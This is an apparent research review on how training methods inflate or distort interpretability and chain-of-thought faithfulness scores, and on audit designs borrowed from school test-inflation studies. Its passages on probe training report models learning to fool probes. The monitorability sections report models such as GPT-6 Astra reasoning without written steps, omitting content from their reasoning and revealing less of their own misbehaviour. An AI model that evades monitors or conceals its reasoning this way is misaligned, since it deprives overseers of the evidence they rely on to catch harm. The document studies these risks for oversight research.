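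McGrath concedes that simple training against a probe fails because the model learns to fool the probe. To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. The model in training could change its text but not the activations the probe read, which is close to the separation Byrnes describes. McGrath reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

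Critics doubt that better tools remove the problem. A reply in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing what a model learns would be safe only if people could correctly interpret every part of the change, because training pressure would otherwise shift to the parts they don't understand. The frozen probes in the 2026 experiments failed in much the same way, as harmful behavior continued in directions they did not measure.

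McGrath also proposes measuring progress in interpretability by success in training, since most existing benchmarks measure proxies with no clear link to results that matter. This would reward tools for being useful, which is an advantage over an erasure score. But it measures control rather than transparency. The updated probes, for example, made Llama less harmful but did not reveal that it would start offering recipes.

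A third position is that researchers should find out how much damage such training does before anyone decides whether to use it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in February 2026 that this research is reasonable, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees. All training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, so it is unclear why activations should be off limits when outputs are not. Some goals may also be easier to specify inside a model, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because it is being tested. The rule against training on activations also protects tools that are not yet dependable enough to judge a model's safety.

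The main reply is that developers need interpretability as a held-out test. If a model behaves well in every conversation they check, its activations might be the only evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Once developers have trained on those activations, a good interpretability result is no longer independent evidence that the model will behave well. McGrath calls this a real tension and suggests using faster tools during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing, but acknowledges that all such solutions are still hypothetical. He adds that tools built on the same assumptions about how models store information may share the same weaknesses.

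The probe experiments are evidence against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's rule, since training on probes did not destroy the ability to detect harm, dishonesty or toxicity. They are less reassuring about the cases that motivate the rule. Their models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers could check the results by grading the models' text. Probes are most valuable when the text shows no sign of the behavior, and in those cases a developer could not use grading to discover that the penalty had reached zero while the behavior stayed the same. A new linear probe would only partly replace grading, because it resembles the probes used in training, just as the parallel form in the 1991 school study resembled the district's own test.

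## Comparisons of models trained in different ways

Developers usually choose training methods to improve a model's answers or make it harder to fool, but these choices can also change its interpretability scores. Anyone who ranks models by such scores needs to know how large these side effects are.

An early example came from adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to keep its prediction when someone alters a few words to fool it. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz reported in *Robust Infidelity* (2023) that this training changes a text classifier's erasure scores, and that comparing models by these scores is misleading. A likely reason for the change is that attackers and erasure tests both alter the words that matter most to the output. If a film-review classifier learns to keep its prediction without the word "great", its comprehensiveness may fall. This lower score is accurate if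 the classifier now relies on more of the words in an intact review, but not if it has only learned to cope with altered reviews. Normalizing the scores, as Edin and colleagues do, can't distinguish these cases.

### The same habit, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an odd habit, to test whether interpretability tools find it. Because the researchers know the habit, they can check a tool's findings against a correct answer, which they lack for attributions. The scores measure how well a tool finds the hidden habit, not how faithful an attribution is.

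The study gave each model one of three harmless habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true (such as that the oven should be at 450°F), favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The researchers trained 61 models, starting from two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Some were trained on example conversations, some on invented documents such as news articles, and some on pairs of responses marked to show which was better. Each of these had two versions, one with only the habit's data and one with an equal amount of unrelated data added, making six methods. A seventh method rebuilt the preference-training stage of OLMo's published training process with the habit already in the data, which is the closest of the seven to how a habit might arise by accident.

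A model that mentions submarines constantly gives an interpretability tool more to find than one that rarely does, so a difference in scores might only reflect the strength of the habit. To prevent this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until all the models trained to have the same habit showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the version from the rebuilt stage. The exceptions were the OLMo models that learned about cakes from documents, which showed the habit slightly less often. The researchers also checked that the habits hardly ever appeared in unrelated conversations, and they left out of the main results a few models whose habit could be guessed from their ordinary text. Because the habits were about equally strong, the remaining differences in scores are much better evidence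 about the effects of training.

They tested four techniques:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- **Activation steering** adds the average difference in activations between the trained model and the original while the model writes, which can exaggerate the habit.
- **The logit lens** translates activations into the words they promote.
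- **The Jacobian lens** does the same but corrects for differences between layers.

For the oracles and steering, a language model that did not know the habit had to guess it from the results. These are the average shares of correct guesses with activation oracles:

| How the model acquired the habit | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, rebuilt preference stage only | 10.8% |
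| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher given preference training afterward | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained in the rebuilt stage | 4.8% |

In distillation, a clean copy of one base model learned from responses written by a trained version of the other. The researchers made 96 such students and matched them to their teachers in how often they showed the habit. The oracles still found the habit in these students less than half as often as in directly trained models.

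The choice of direct training method also mattered. Two of the OLMo submarine models mentioned submarines about equally often, on 74.9% and 75.2% of test prompts. At one layer, however, the logit lens gave submarine-related words a total probability of 0.101 in the model trained on preferences and 0.003 in the one trained on conversations, and the smaller value may be noise. The rebuilt preference stage produced some of the lowest scores with oracles and steering for every habit, but the other methods had no consistent order.

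Changing only the source of the training data also affected the scores, which were generally lower when the researchers used synthetic data for the submarine habit instead of examples from existing datasets. Unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models with oracles, it substantially lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

The large differences are probably not due to chance, because training the cake models on the same data in three different orders hardly changed their scores. However, the tools did badly on most of the cake models, so the scores had little room to vary.

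Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's more ordinary responses and might not pick up that style. If so, the tools were partly detecting how researchers had planted the habit. Their scores would then overstate how well they could find a habit that arose in ordinary training, even though nobody trained a model to suit the tools.

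The lower score may also be correct. The oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the habit, and if a student's habit is more closely tied to its trigger, there is less to find in those activations. Matching how often the habit appears can't rule this out. The spread in scores also depended on how the oracles were used. Oracles that compared a model with its original version gave very different scores for the Italian-food models, but oracles that read the trained model alone gave roughly the same score for all of them.

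### Newer models on hint tests

Researchers who compare published models have much less control. In Young's hint test of 12 reasoning models, acknowledgment rates differed by up to 50 percentage points. Model size, measured by the number of parameters used for each word, explained only 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Newer versions scored higher in both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and Young thinks that better training may explain it. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the grader:

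| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as grader | Keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (newer) | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (newer) | 68.3% | 98.9% |

One grader, Claude, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Switching from Claude to the second grader shrinks DeepSeek's improvement from 15 points to 3, increases Qwen's from 12 to 32, and moves Qwen3.5 from seventh to first. These figures don't support Young's claim that the relative rankings are stable across the two graders.

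The newer models may have scored higher because their reasoning is more faithful, or because their training data included similar tests. By 2023, researchers had published hint tests in which a supposed expert suggests an answer, so developers of later models had more opportunity to include such material, deliberately or not. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek or Qwen did so. Of the 12 models, Young describes only the two OLMo models as fully open, with public training data that outsiders could search for such prompts.

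A third possibility is that newer models tend to mention everything in the prompt. Qwen3.5 fits this fairly well. Its reasoning contained words related to the hint in 99.3% of the answers that a hint had changed. Yet when the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude judged that the reasoning depended on it in only 24.2% of cases. Qwen3.5 may often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for its answer. The results don't show how often the models also mention hints that didn't affect their answers. Researchers also disagree about whether mentioning a hint is the right standard, as the dispute over training on hints showed.

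The overall rate can rise even when a model acknowledges each kind of hint as often as before, because the rate also depends on which hints the model follows. Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Suppose two models have these rates. If half of one model's hint-driven answers come from each kind of hint, its overall rate is 57%. If 90% of the other's come from answer-key hints, its overall rate is 75%.

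Someone who reads only the final answer would learn about the hint far less often from the newer DeepSeek model than from DeepSeek-R1, although the newer model's reasoning scores higher. In a rougher keyword count, hint-related words appeared in 97.8% of the newer model's reasoning and 5.3% of its final answers, compared with 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

The choice of test can affect acknowledgment rates more than the version of the model does. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% in Young's study. This 36-point gap is more than twice the difference between the two DeepSeek versions. Young suggests that it is explained by more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

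### Newer models that are harder to monitor

Late in 2026, two large studies of monitorability found changes in the opposite direction. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect particular properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being completely faithful, so these results are not directly comparable with Young's.

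In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, called controllability. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

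OpenAI's earlier results were more favorable. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, and that longer reasoning improved it. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over their reasoning, and even less after more training. Side effects measured on one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

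The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

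If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, it may still use what it writes, but its written reasoning is less likely to be necessary for the answer. Someone monitoring the model therefore has less reason to assume that the important steps will appear there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports more direct tests, in which Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its own misbehavior than that of earlier models.

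Wang and colleagues' results also show why training can unintentionally lower a score. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning.

### When the training is undisclosed

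These comparisons are strong evidence that scores depend on training, but they can't show by themselves whether a difference is real or inflated. Szablewski and colleagues could at least narrow down the causes because they controlled the training. People outside a company usually can't tell which data, rewards or architecture differ between one published model and the next.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Other researchers can now check the results, but models trained later could have seen the tests, which could inflate their scores. If a later model scores higher, outsiders will need to know whether its training data included the tests. A lower score is harder to attribute to this exposure, though a model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it.

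Even the developer may not know everything that affected a score. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which could have taught them to write reasoning that pleased the grader. It investigated and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence reassuring enough to remove about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI could investigate because it had the training records, but an outsider with only the models' scores would not have known about the problem.

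draganover wants all leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems they can solve without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. That would help outsiders judge whether a fall in monitorability is a side effect of greater capability. It would not help them interpret a rise on a hint test, for which they would need to know whether the training data contained similar hints and whether any reward depended on the written reasoning.

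## How schools have audited inflated scores

Outsiders who can't see how a developer trained a model have to detect inflation from test results alone. Education researchers have a similar problem, because they rarely know how each teacher prepared a class. They have compared state scores with scores on a separate audit test, such as NAEP, and have also tried placing audit questions inside New York's state test.

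### Problems with a separate test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes several weaknesses of separate audit tests. Often no suitable test exists. NAEP, for example, does not run every year and covers only three grades, so it can't check a state's seventh-grade scores. Even when a second test exists, people may dispute whether it covers the right content. It also usually has a different scale, so a ten-point gain on one test has no direct equivalent on the other.

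The students who take the two tests may also differ. Schools may exempt different students from each test, and these exemptions may change over time. If only a sample of schools takes the audit, the sample can change too, by accident or on purpose. Koretz and Béguin also consider low student effort on the audit a risk, even when researchers compare only trends. Writing a new audit test would solve only some of these problems.

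Disputes about what tests cover can make an audit almost useless. After Congress passed No Child Left Behind, a law that held schools accountable for their state test scores, the board that oversees NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP to check those scores. The panel decided that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests could differ in format, difficulty and other respects. By that standard, NAEP would have confirmed even New York's inflated eighth-grade gain.

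Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the state test with what the test is meant to measure. If people want to know how much mathematics students have learned, a gain that disappears when the format changes is evidence against the state score. They therefore want audit designers to first specify what the scores are supposed to show.

### Audit questions inside the main test

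Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test with some audit questions mixed in. The audit questions cover the same subject but avoid the predictable features that teachers can exploit. Students answer both kinds of question on the same test, which largely removes the problems of effort, exemptions and sampling. If they do much worse on the audit questions, or fall further behind on them each year, the main score may be inflated.

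Some audit questions check for reallocation by covering important content that the ordinary questions leave out. Others check for coaching by keeping the content and changing the style. If a test always shows straight-line graphs that slope upward and cross the vertical axis above zero, an audit question could show a line that slopes downward. Koretz and colleagues suggest a Pythagorean question that allows a calculator and doesn't have a whole-number answer, to catch students who have only memorized whole-number triangles.

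Style can affect results even when the content stays the same. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study in which Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless examined mathematics questions from the GRE, a US graduate school admission test. Questions that copied both the content and the style of another question were generally easier than those that copied only its content. Questions that copied only the style were the hardest, perhaps because their familiar look distracted people from what was being asked.

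Anyone who compares several years of a test can see what it repeats, but omissions are harder to find. A missing standard is easy to notice, but only someone who keeps the whole subject in mind will notice when a small part of one is missing. Counting the standards on the test doesn't solve this, because most standards can be tested in many ways, so a test could include a question on every standard and still leave out most of the subject.

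### Finding a benchmark

An audit question may be harder than an ordinary one for reasons unrelated to coaching. Researchers therefore need a benchmark, which is the gap between the two kinds of question that would exist without any coaching. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs:

| Audit questions | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same set every year from the first year | The first year provides a benchmark before coaching begins | Designers must guess which patterns teachers will exploit |
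| Several sets in the first year, then one set at a time | Each set returns only occasionally, so it is harder to coach | Designers need more questions, and the sets must differ in style |
| Added after two or more years | Designers can study past tests and preparation books first | There is no benchmark |
| One set from the first year and another added later | The first set connects the later one to the original scale | The test needs more space, and the first set must stay free of inflation |
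| Added later and also given to students elsewhere | Students who were not coached for the test provide a benchmark | It is expensive, and those students may have a different curriculum or make less effort |

Audit questions added after scores have become inflated may not reveal the inflation, because of how test makers compare one year with the next. They repeat some questions, called linking items, and assume that these stay equally difficult. Suppose coaching raises the share of students who answer the linking items correctly from 60% to 70%, although the students know no more mathematics. The standard calculation treats this as real growth. If the test makers then add audit questions that only 50% answer correctly, the calculation treats the audit questions as harder, because the inflation is already part of the scale.

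Giving the questions to students in another state or district avoids this problem, but those students may not try hard. Koretz and Béguin know of a high school trial in which most students skipped the difficult written questions. If audit questions require more writing than ordinary ones, unmotivated students will make them look harder than they are. A coached class's poor results on those questions would then look normal, and the audit would underestimate inflation.

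Without a benchmark, researchers can still compare the gap across groups. It should be larger in schools that coach more, even if the audit questions were harder to begin with. Koretz and Barron tried a version of this with Kentucky's test in 1998, using new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were somewhat harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools with larger gains. There was no such pattern in reading. Koretz and Béguin think this study underestimated what the method can do, because the new questions were similar to the old ones and coaching may have helped with both.

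### Building audit questions for New York

Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick commented on the proposal for self-monitoring assessments in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2010), before anyone had tried one. Koretz and colleagues ran the first three trials with New York's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. They wanted to find out whether audit questions could detect inflation that was already known to exist, not to measure its size.

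To write the questions, the researchers traced how a broad subject narrows into a particular test. They found four places where this happens and wrote a type of audit question for each:

| Where the narrowing happens | Example | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject to the state's standards | The standards leave out important material that NAEP includes | Covers the missing material |
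| From the standards to the test | The test never includes a certain standard | Covers that standard |
| In the wording of a standard | A standard mentions only the angles formed where a line crosses two parallel lines | Goes slightly beyond the wording |
| From a standard to its questions | A standard includes several ways to transform a shape, but the questions ask only about rotation | Asks about another transformation |

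For the last step, the researchers sorted several years of past questions by standard and looked for repeated content and presentation. The two lead researchers separately judged which of the standards that the test had always omitted were suitable. They preferred standards that require reasoning over those that require only vocabulary or a routine procedure. They adapted most of their audit questions from published ones, including some from NAEP, the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state tests, and an international test.

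The first type in the table is the most controversial, since a school can reasonably object to being audited on material that the state never told it to teach. The researchers made questions of the last two types only slightly different from ordinary ones, so that a gap in scores would be unlikely to come from an unrelated difference in difficulty. But if an audit question is too similar to an ordinary one, the same coaching will help with both.

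### Three pilots and one comparison

The first pilot used a separate field test, which the state ran to try out new questions. The researchers put six audit questions in random positions on each version and matched each with an ordinary question on similar content. The samples were small, and students may not have tried hard on a field test.

The second pilot put audit questions in the real test. The state divided its schools into four representative groups and gave each group a different version of the test, with at most four audit questions per student. The researchers compared results on these questions with results on the other questions.

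The third pilot was unplanned. In response to concerns about inflation, the state made its tests longer and added questions on standards it had never tested. The researchers treated the new questions as an audit. This gave them very large samples and more audit questions per student, but no control over the questions.

In all three pilots, the researchers subtracted each student's share of correct answers on the audit questions, $A$, from the share on the ordinary questions, $N$. The gap has three parts:

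$$N - A = I + d + e$$

Here $I$ is inflation, $d$ is any other systematic difference between the two kinds of question, and $e$ is random error. The state's testing program was already several years old, so the researchers had no uninflated first year with which to separate $I$ from $d$. But if $d$ is the same for two groups of students, it cancels when one group's average gap is subtracted from the other's:

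$$\overline{(N-A)}_1 - \overline{(N-A)}_2 \approx I_1 - I_2$$

This is called a difference-in-differences analysis. Suppose one group answers 70% of the ordinary questions and 55% of the audit questions correctly, and another group answers 75% and 68%. The gaps are 15 and 7 points, so scores in the first group are inflated by about 8 points more than in the second. The method can't detect inflation that both groups share, so if coaching had raised every student's score by 20 points, the result would be zero.

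The most important comparison involved students who had scored up to three points below the "Proficient" cutoff the year before. When officials judge schools by how many students reach that level, teachers have the most to gain from helping students just below it. Koretz and colleagues cite studies in which such students made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. They also compared students by income and race, because earlier research had found more drilling on test-style questions in schools with many poor or minority students.

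### Results of the pilots

A gap based on four or six audit questions is a very noisy measure of one student. Koretz and colleagues calculated its reliability, which is 1 if a measure contains no random error and 0 if it contains nothing else. They set a very lenient minimum of 0.05, but nearly half of the test versions still failed to reach it. These are the results for the 13 that remained:

| Grade | Usable versions | Gap for students just below the cut, compared with other students |
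|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Larger in all seven, with p < 0.001 in six |
| 7 | 2 | Larger in both |
| 8 | 4 | Larger in one, about equal in another, no clear pattern in the other two |

The fourth-grade results are the most convincing because they come from all three pilots and from separate samples of students. They also don't depend on the controversial questions about material outside the state's standards. Two of the seven versions used only such questions for the audit, and the effect was weaker in those two than in the other versions from the same pilots.

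Income and race had smaller and less consistent effects. In the third pilot, low-income fourth graders had a larger gap than others, but this effect was about a third as large as that of being just below the cut. Black and Hispanic fourth graders usually had larger gaps in the second and third pilots but not in the first. Among seventh graders, the third pilot's results matched all of the researchers' predictions about income and race. The first pilot showed no significant effect of either in that grade.

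In most seventh-grade versions, the audit questions were barely harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests they weren't different enough to work as an audit. The eighth-grade test in the third pilot failed even though that pilot had the most audit questions. Students did about equally well on both kinds of question, and those who did well on one kind generally did well on the other.

Koretz and colleagues noticed that the ordinary eighth-grade questions had also become harder that year. They suspect the state had made the whole test less predictable, so the audit questions no longer stood out. A small gap might therefore mean either that the main test had improved or that the audit questions were badly chosen.

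They blame the null results mainly on having too few audit questions. They also had no earlier research on how to design such questions and no data on how New York teachers prepared students, so they had to guess from past tests. They can't tell from their data which of these problems mattered most.

The positive results depend on $d$ being the same for all students, which is doubtful if the audit questions are harder, as they were in fourth grade. A very strong student answers almost everything correctly, so their scores on easier and harder questions differ less than an average student's do.

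A standard model of test answers shows how large this effect could be. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a student's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose the ordinary questions have a difficulty of 0 and the audit questions a difficulty of 1. An uncoached student with an ability of 0.5 would answer 62% of the ordinary questions and 38% of the audit questions correctly, a gap of 24 points. An uncoached student with an ability of 3 would answer 95% and 88% correctly, a gap of 7 points.

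Students just below the cut could therefore have larger gaps than stronger students even if nobody had coached them. The researchers can't rule this out because they adjusted for income and race but not for each student's earlier score. They got similar results when they also included students up to two points above the cut. This fits both explanations, since teachers might worry about those students too, and students on both sides of the cut have similar ability. A stronger test would compare students with similar earlier scores in schools under more and less pressure.

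### Keeping an audit unpredictable

Once an audit question has appeared on a test, teachers can prepare students for it. Koretz and Béguin think this risk is limited if the audit questions have no obvious pattern, because teachers gain little by drilling a type of question that rarely returns. They also suggest rotating the sets of questions, or giving them to only a sample of students in the first year. Audit questions might even discourage coaching.

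These expectations are reasonable, but the New York pilots didn't test them. The second pilot reused many questions from the first, including all the seventh-grade ones, but only small samples of students had seen them before. The researchers did not follow the same questions over several years, so it is unknown how often an audit question can be used before it stops detecting inflation. Questions on a standard that the state has never tested may become less useful especially fast, since teachers can expect that standard once it has appeared.

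Making the entire test unpredictable would remove the need for separate audit questions. Koretz and Béguin consider this impractical because test makers would have to write too many new questions and would struggle to compare scores across years.

*Pay for Percentile*, a 2012 paper by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal, proposes avoiding the second problem by using one test to reward teachers and another to measure progress. Teachers' pay would depend on how their students rank against similar students elsewhere who take the same test. The ranks don't compare one year's results with another's, so the test could be completely new each time, and teachers would have little reason to study old ones. A separate test with no consequences for teachers would track how much students learn over time.

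This division removes the direct incentive to distort the measurement, but students might still make little effort on the measuring test. Teachers could also neglect any topic that the test that determines pay always leaves out, and the measuring test would reveal the loss only if it covered that topic.

Any audit also needs someone willing to run it. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in the US system has an incentive to produce the largest possible gains in scores, and that audit questions can only leave those gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They conclude that self-monitoring assessments will require either a change in policy or an independent organization with no stake in the results.

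## Audit designs for interpretability scores

Unlike education researchers, people who study models can invent new perturbations and decide in advance what a model will rely on. This makes at least six kinds of audit possible. Most published examples had another purpose, such as choosing between attribution methods or ranking models by ability. They show how the designs work but provide little evidence of how common inflation is.

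### Perturbations that training did not include

The most direct audit repeats a test with a kind of perturbation the model was not trained on. If masked training only taught a film-review classifier how to respond to the mask symbol, its higher score should disappear when the researcher removes words in some other way.

Some scores make this change easy. Shanklin and colleagues describe one called infidelity, which compares the change that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. Write $s$ for the model's output, $\phi$ for the attributions and $I$ for the amount subtracted from each part of the input $x$:

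$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower infidelity score is better. The formula works for any set of perturbations, so an auditor can keep the formula and draw $I$ from a different set. But *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), which uses infidelity to score image explanations, warns that every choice of perturbations biases the score in its own way. Two tests can therefore disagree even about a model trained for neither, so an audit should compare gains rather than single scores.

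In a hypothetical audit, two film-review classifiers start from the same weights, and only one gets masked training. A researcher computes comprehensiveness for both, first by masking the highlighted words and then by replacing them with words that keep the review natural.

| | Mask symbol | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Mask-trained model | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gain | 0.30 | 0.06 |

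The difference in differences is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, so most of the gain did not carry over. It is tempting to conclude that 0.24 of the new score is inflation, but the table doesn't show that. Suppose both tests have the same target, $T$, and each adds an error of its own, $m$ for masking and $r$ for replacement. With 0 for the ordinary model and 1 for the mask-trained one, the masking scores are $T_0 + m_0$ and $T_1 + m_1$, and the replacement scores are $T_0 + r_0$ and $T_1 + r_1$. The targets cancel:

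$$\text{difference in differences} = (m_1 - m_0) - (r_1 - r_0)$$

If masked training did not change the replacement error, the masking error rose by 0.24. The calculation doesn't reveal where it started, so both of these accounts fit every number in the first table:

| | Masking error, ordinary | Masking error, mask-trained | Target, ordinary | Target, mask-trained | Replacement error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
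| Inflation | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Repair | −0.24 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | −0.26 |

The repair account can be right only if the replacement test gives both models scores that are much too low. This could easily happen, since replacing "great" with "superb" leaves the review just as positive and hardly lowers the classifier's confidence.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs would reject the audit because an unfamiliar perturbation fails their validity condition. Replacing words partly answers this objection, because the edited reviews resemble the whole reviews the classifier trained on, even though it never trained on the test itself. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests explanations of images with an inpainting model, which fills in missing regions with plausible content. An auditor could do the same, although the model may put back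 what the auditor meant to remove.

The closest existing audit of this kind concerns written reasoning. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to raise one faithfulness score at a time, then measured the other scores. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them, and trained the model either to imitate the best-scoring chain or to prefer it to the worst.

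Four of the scores measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls after a change to the chain. The tester cuts the chain short, inserts a mistake, replaces the chain with filler such as dots, or paraphrases its beginning. The first three changes should lower the probability, so higher scores are better. A paraphrase should make no difference, so the best score is zero. These are some results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

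| Training | Cut short | Mistake | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| On the mistake score | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Merged from models trained on the cut-short and filler scores | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Training on the mistake score nearly doubled it, but left the cut-short score flat and made the paraphrase score worse. The merged model, made by combining the weight changes of two trained models, more than doubled the first three scores but got a worse paraphrase score, which requires the answer to stay the same. An auditor who used only the first three scores would have confirmed the gain and missed the decline.

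Across all three models, training on one of the four scores improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the scores were unrelated, about half would improve by chance, so some of the gain carried over but much of it did not. Training on the four scores more often improved results on a very different test, in 40 of 48 cases. That test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

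Sun and colleagues interpret the failures to transfer as evidence that the scores measure different properties, but inflation would produce the same failures. They do not claim any of the scores is valid. Their study shows that this kind of audit is practical, but the study has the same weakness as the invented example.

### Random explanations as a placebo

An auditor can use a placebo to measure how much of a score gain would occur even with an explanation that contains no information about the model. The auditor highlights words at random and computes the score before and after masked training. If random highlights gain 0.20 in the invented example, the model has become more sensitive to masks in general, and only 0.10 of the 0.30 gain is specific to the real highlights.

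Random explanations can also be used to test the score itself. Chan and colleagues define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Because the more faithful explanation is unknown, they compare real attributions with random ones and assume that the real ones are more faithful. They prove that if this assumption holds with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimated diagnosticity is wrong by less than $\varepsilon$. An auditor could measure diagnosticity on both the ordinary and the mask-trained model. If the mask-trained model has higher comprehensiveness but lower diagnosticity, the score is worse at distinguishing real explanations from random ones on that model.

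Randomly chosen highlights sometimes score higher than those an explanation method produces. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this random dominance. In one of its examples, deleting the 20% of words that two gradient-based methods ranked highest lowered the model's output by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Without the random comparison, this erasure test would have made both explanations look good.

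The comparison is fair only if the random highlights resemble the real ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches its random baseline to the average number of words that the real explanations change. Matching the kind of word would help too, since random highlights include many words such as "the" and "of", and removing them would hardly affect even a well-behaved classifier.

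A placebo of random highlights would expose a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues', which raised the scores of random highlights along with those of LIME. But it can miss a change in the model's behavior that favors one explanation method. If a developer trains a classifier on texts from which LIME has removed the most important words, the classifier may learn to react strongly to those gaps and ignore random ones. LIME's highlights would then gain more than the placebo, and the auditor would mistake this for a better explanation. As a further check, the auditor could use a placebo made of LIME's highlights from an unrelated classifier for the same task. These look like LIME's usual choices but were not computed from the model under test. The check is only partial because two classifiers that learn the same task may rely on many of the same words.

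### Planted features

Masking and replacement tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which features the model relies on. Researchers can solve this for one feature by changing the training data so that the model has to use that feature.

An audit needs a feature that the model relies on, not just one that predicts the label. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave pictures of dogs and birds backgrounds that perfectly matched the label, and assumed that a classifier would use the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a classifier trained on these pictures was also accurate when it saw only the animal, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

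Zhou and colleagues avoid this by first making the original evidence less useful. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. Without the planted feature, a two-class model can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1 - r)$$

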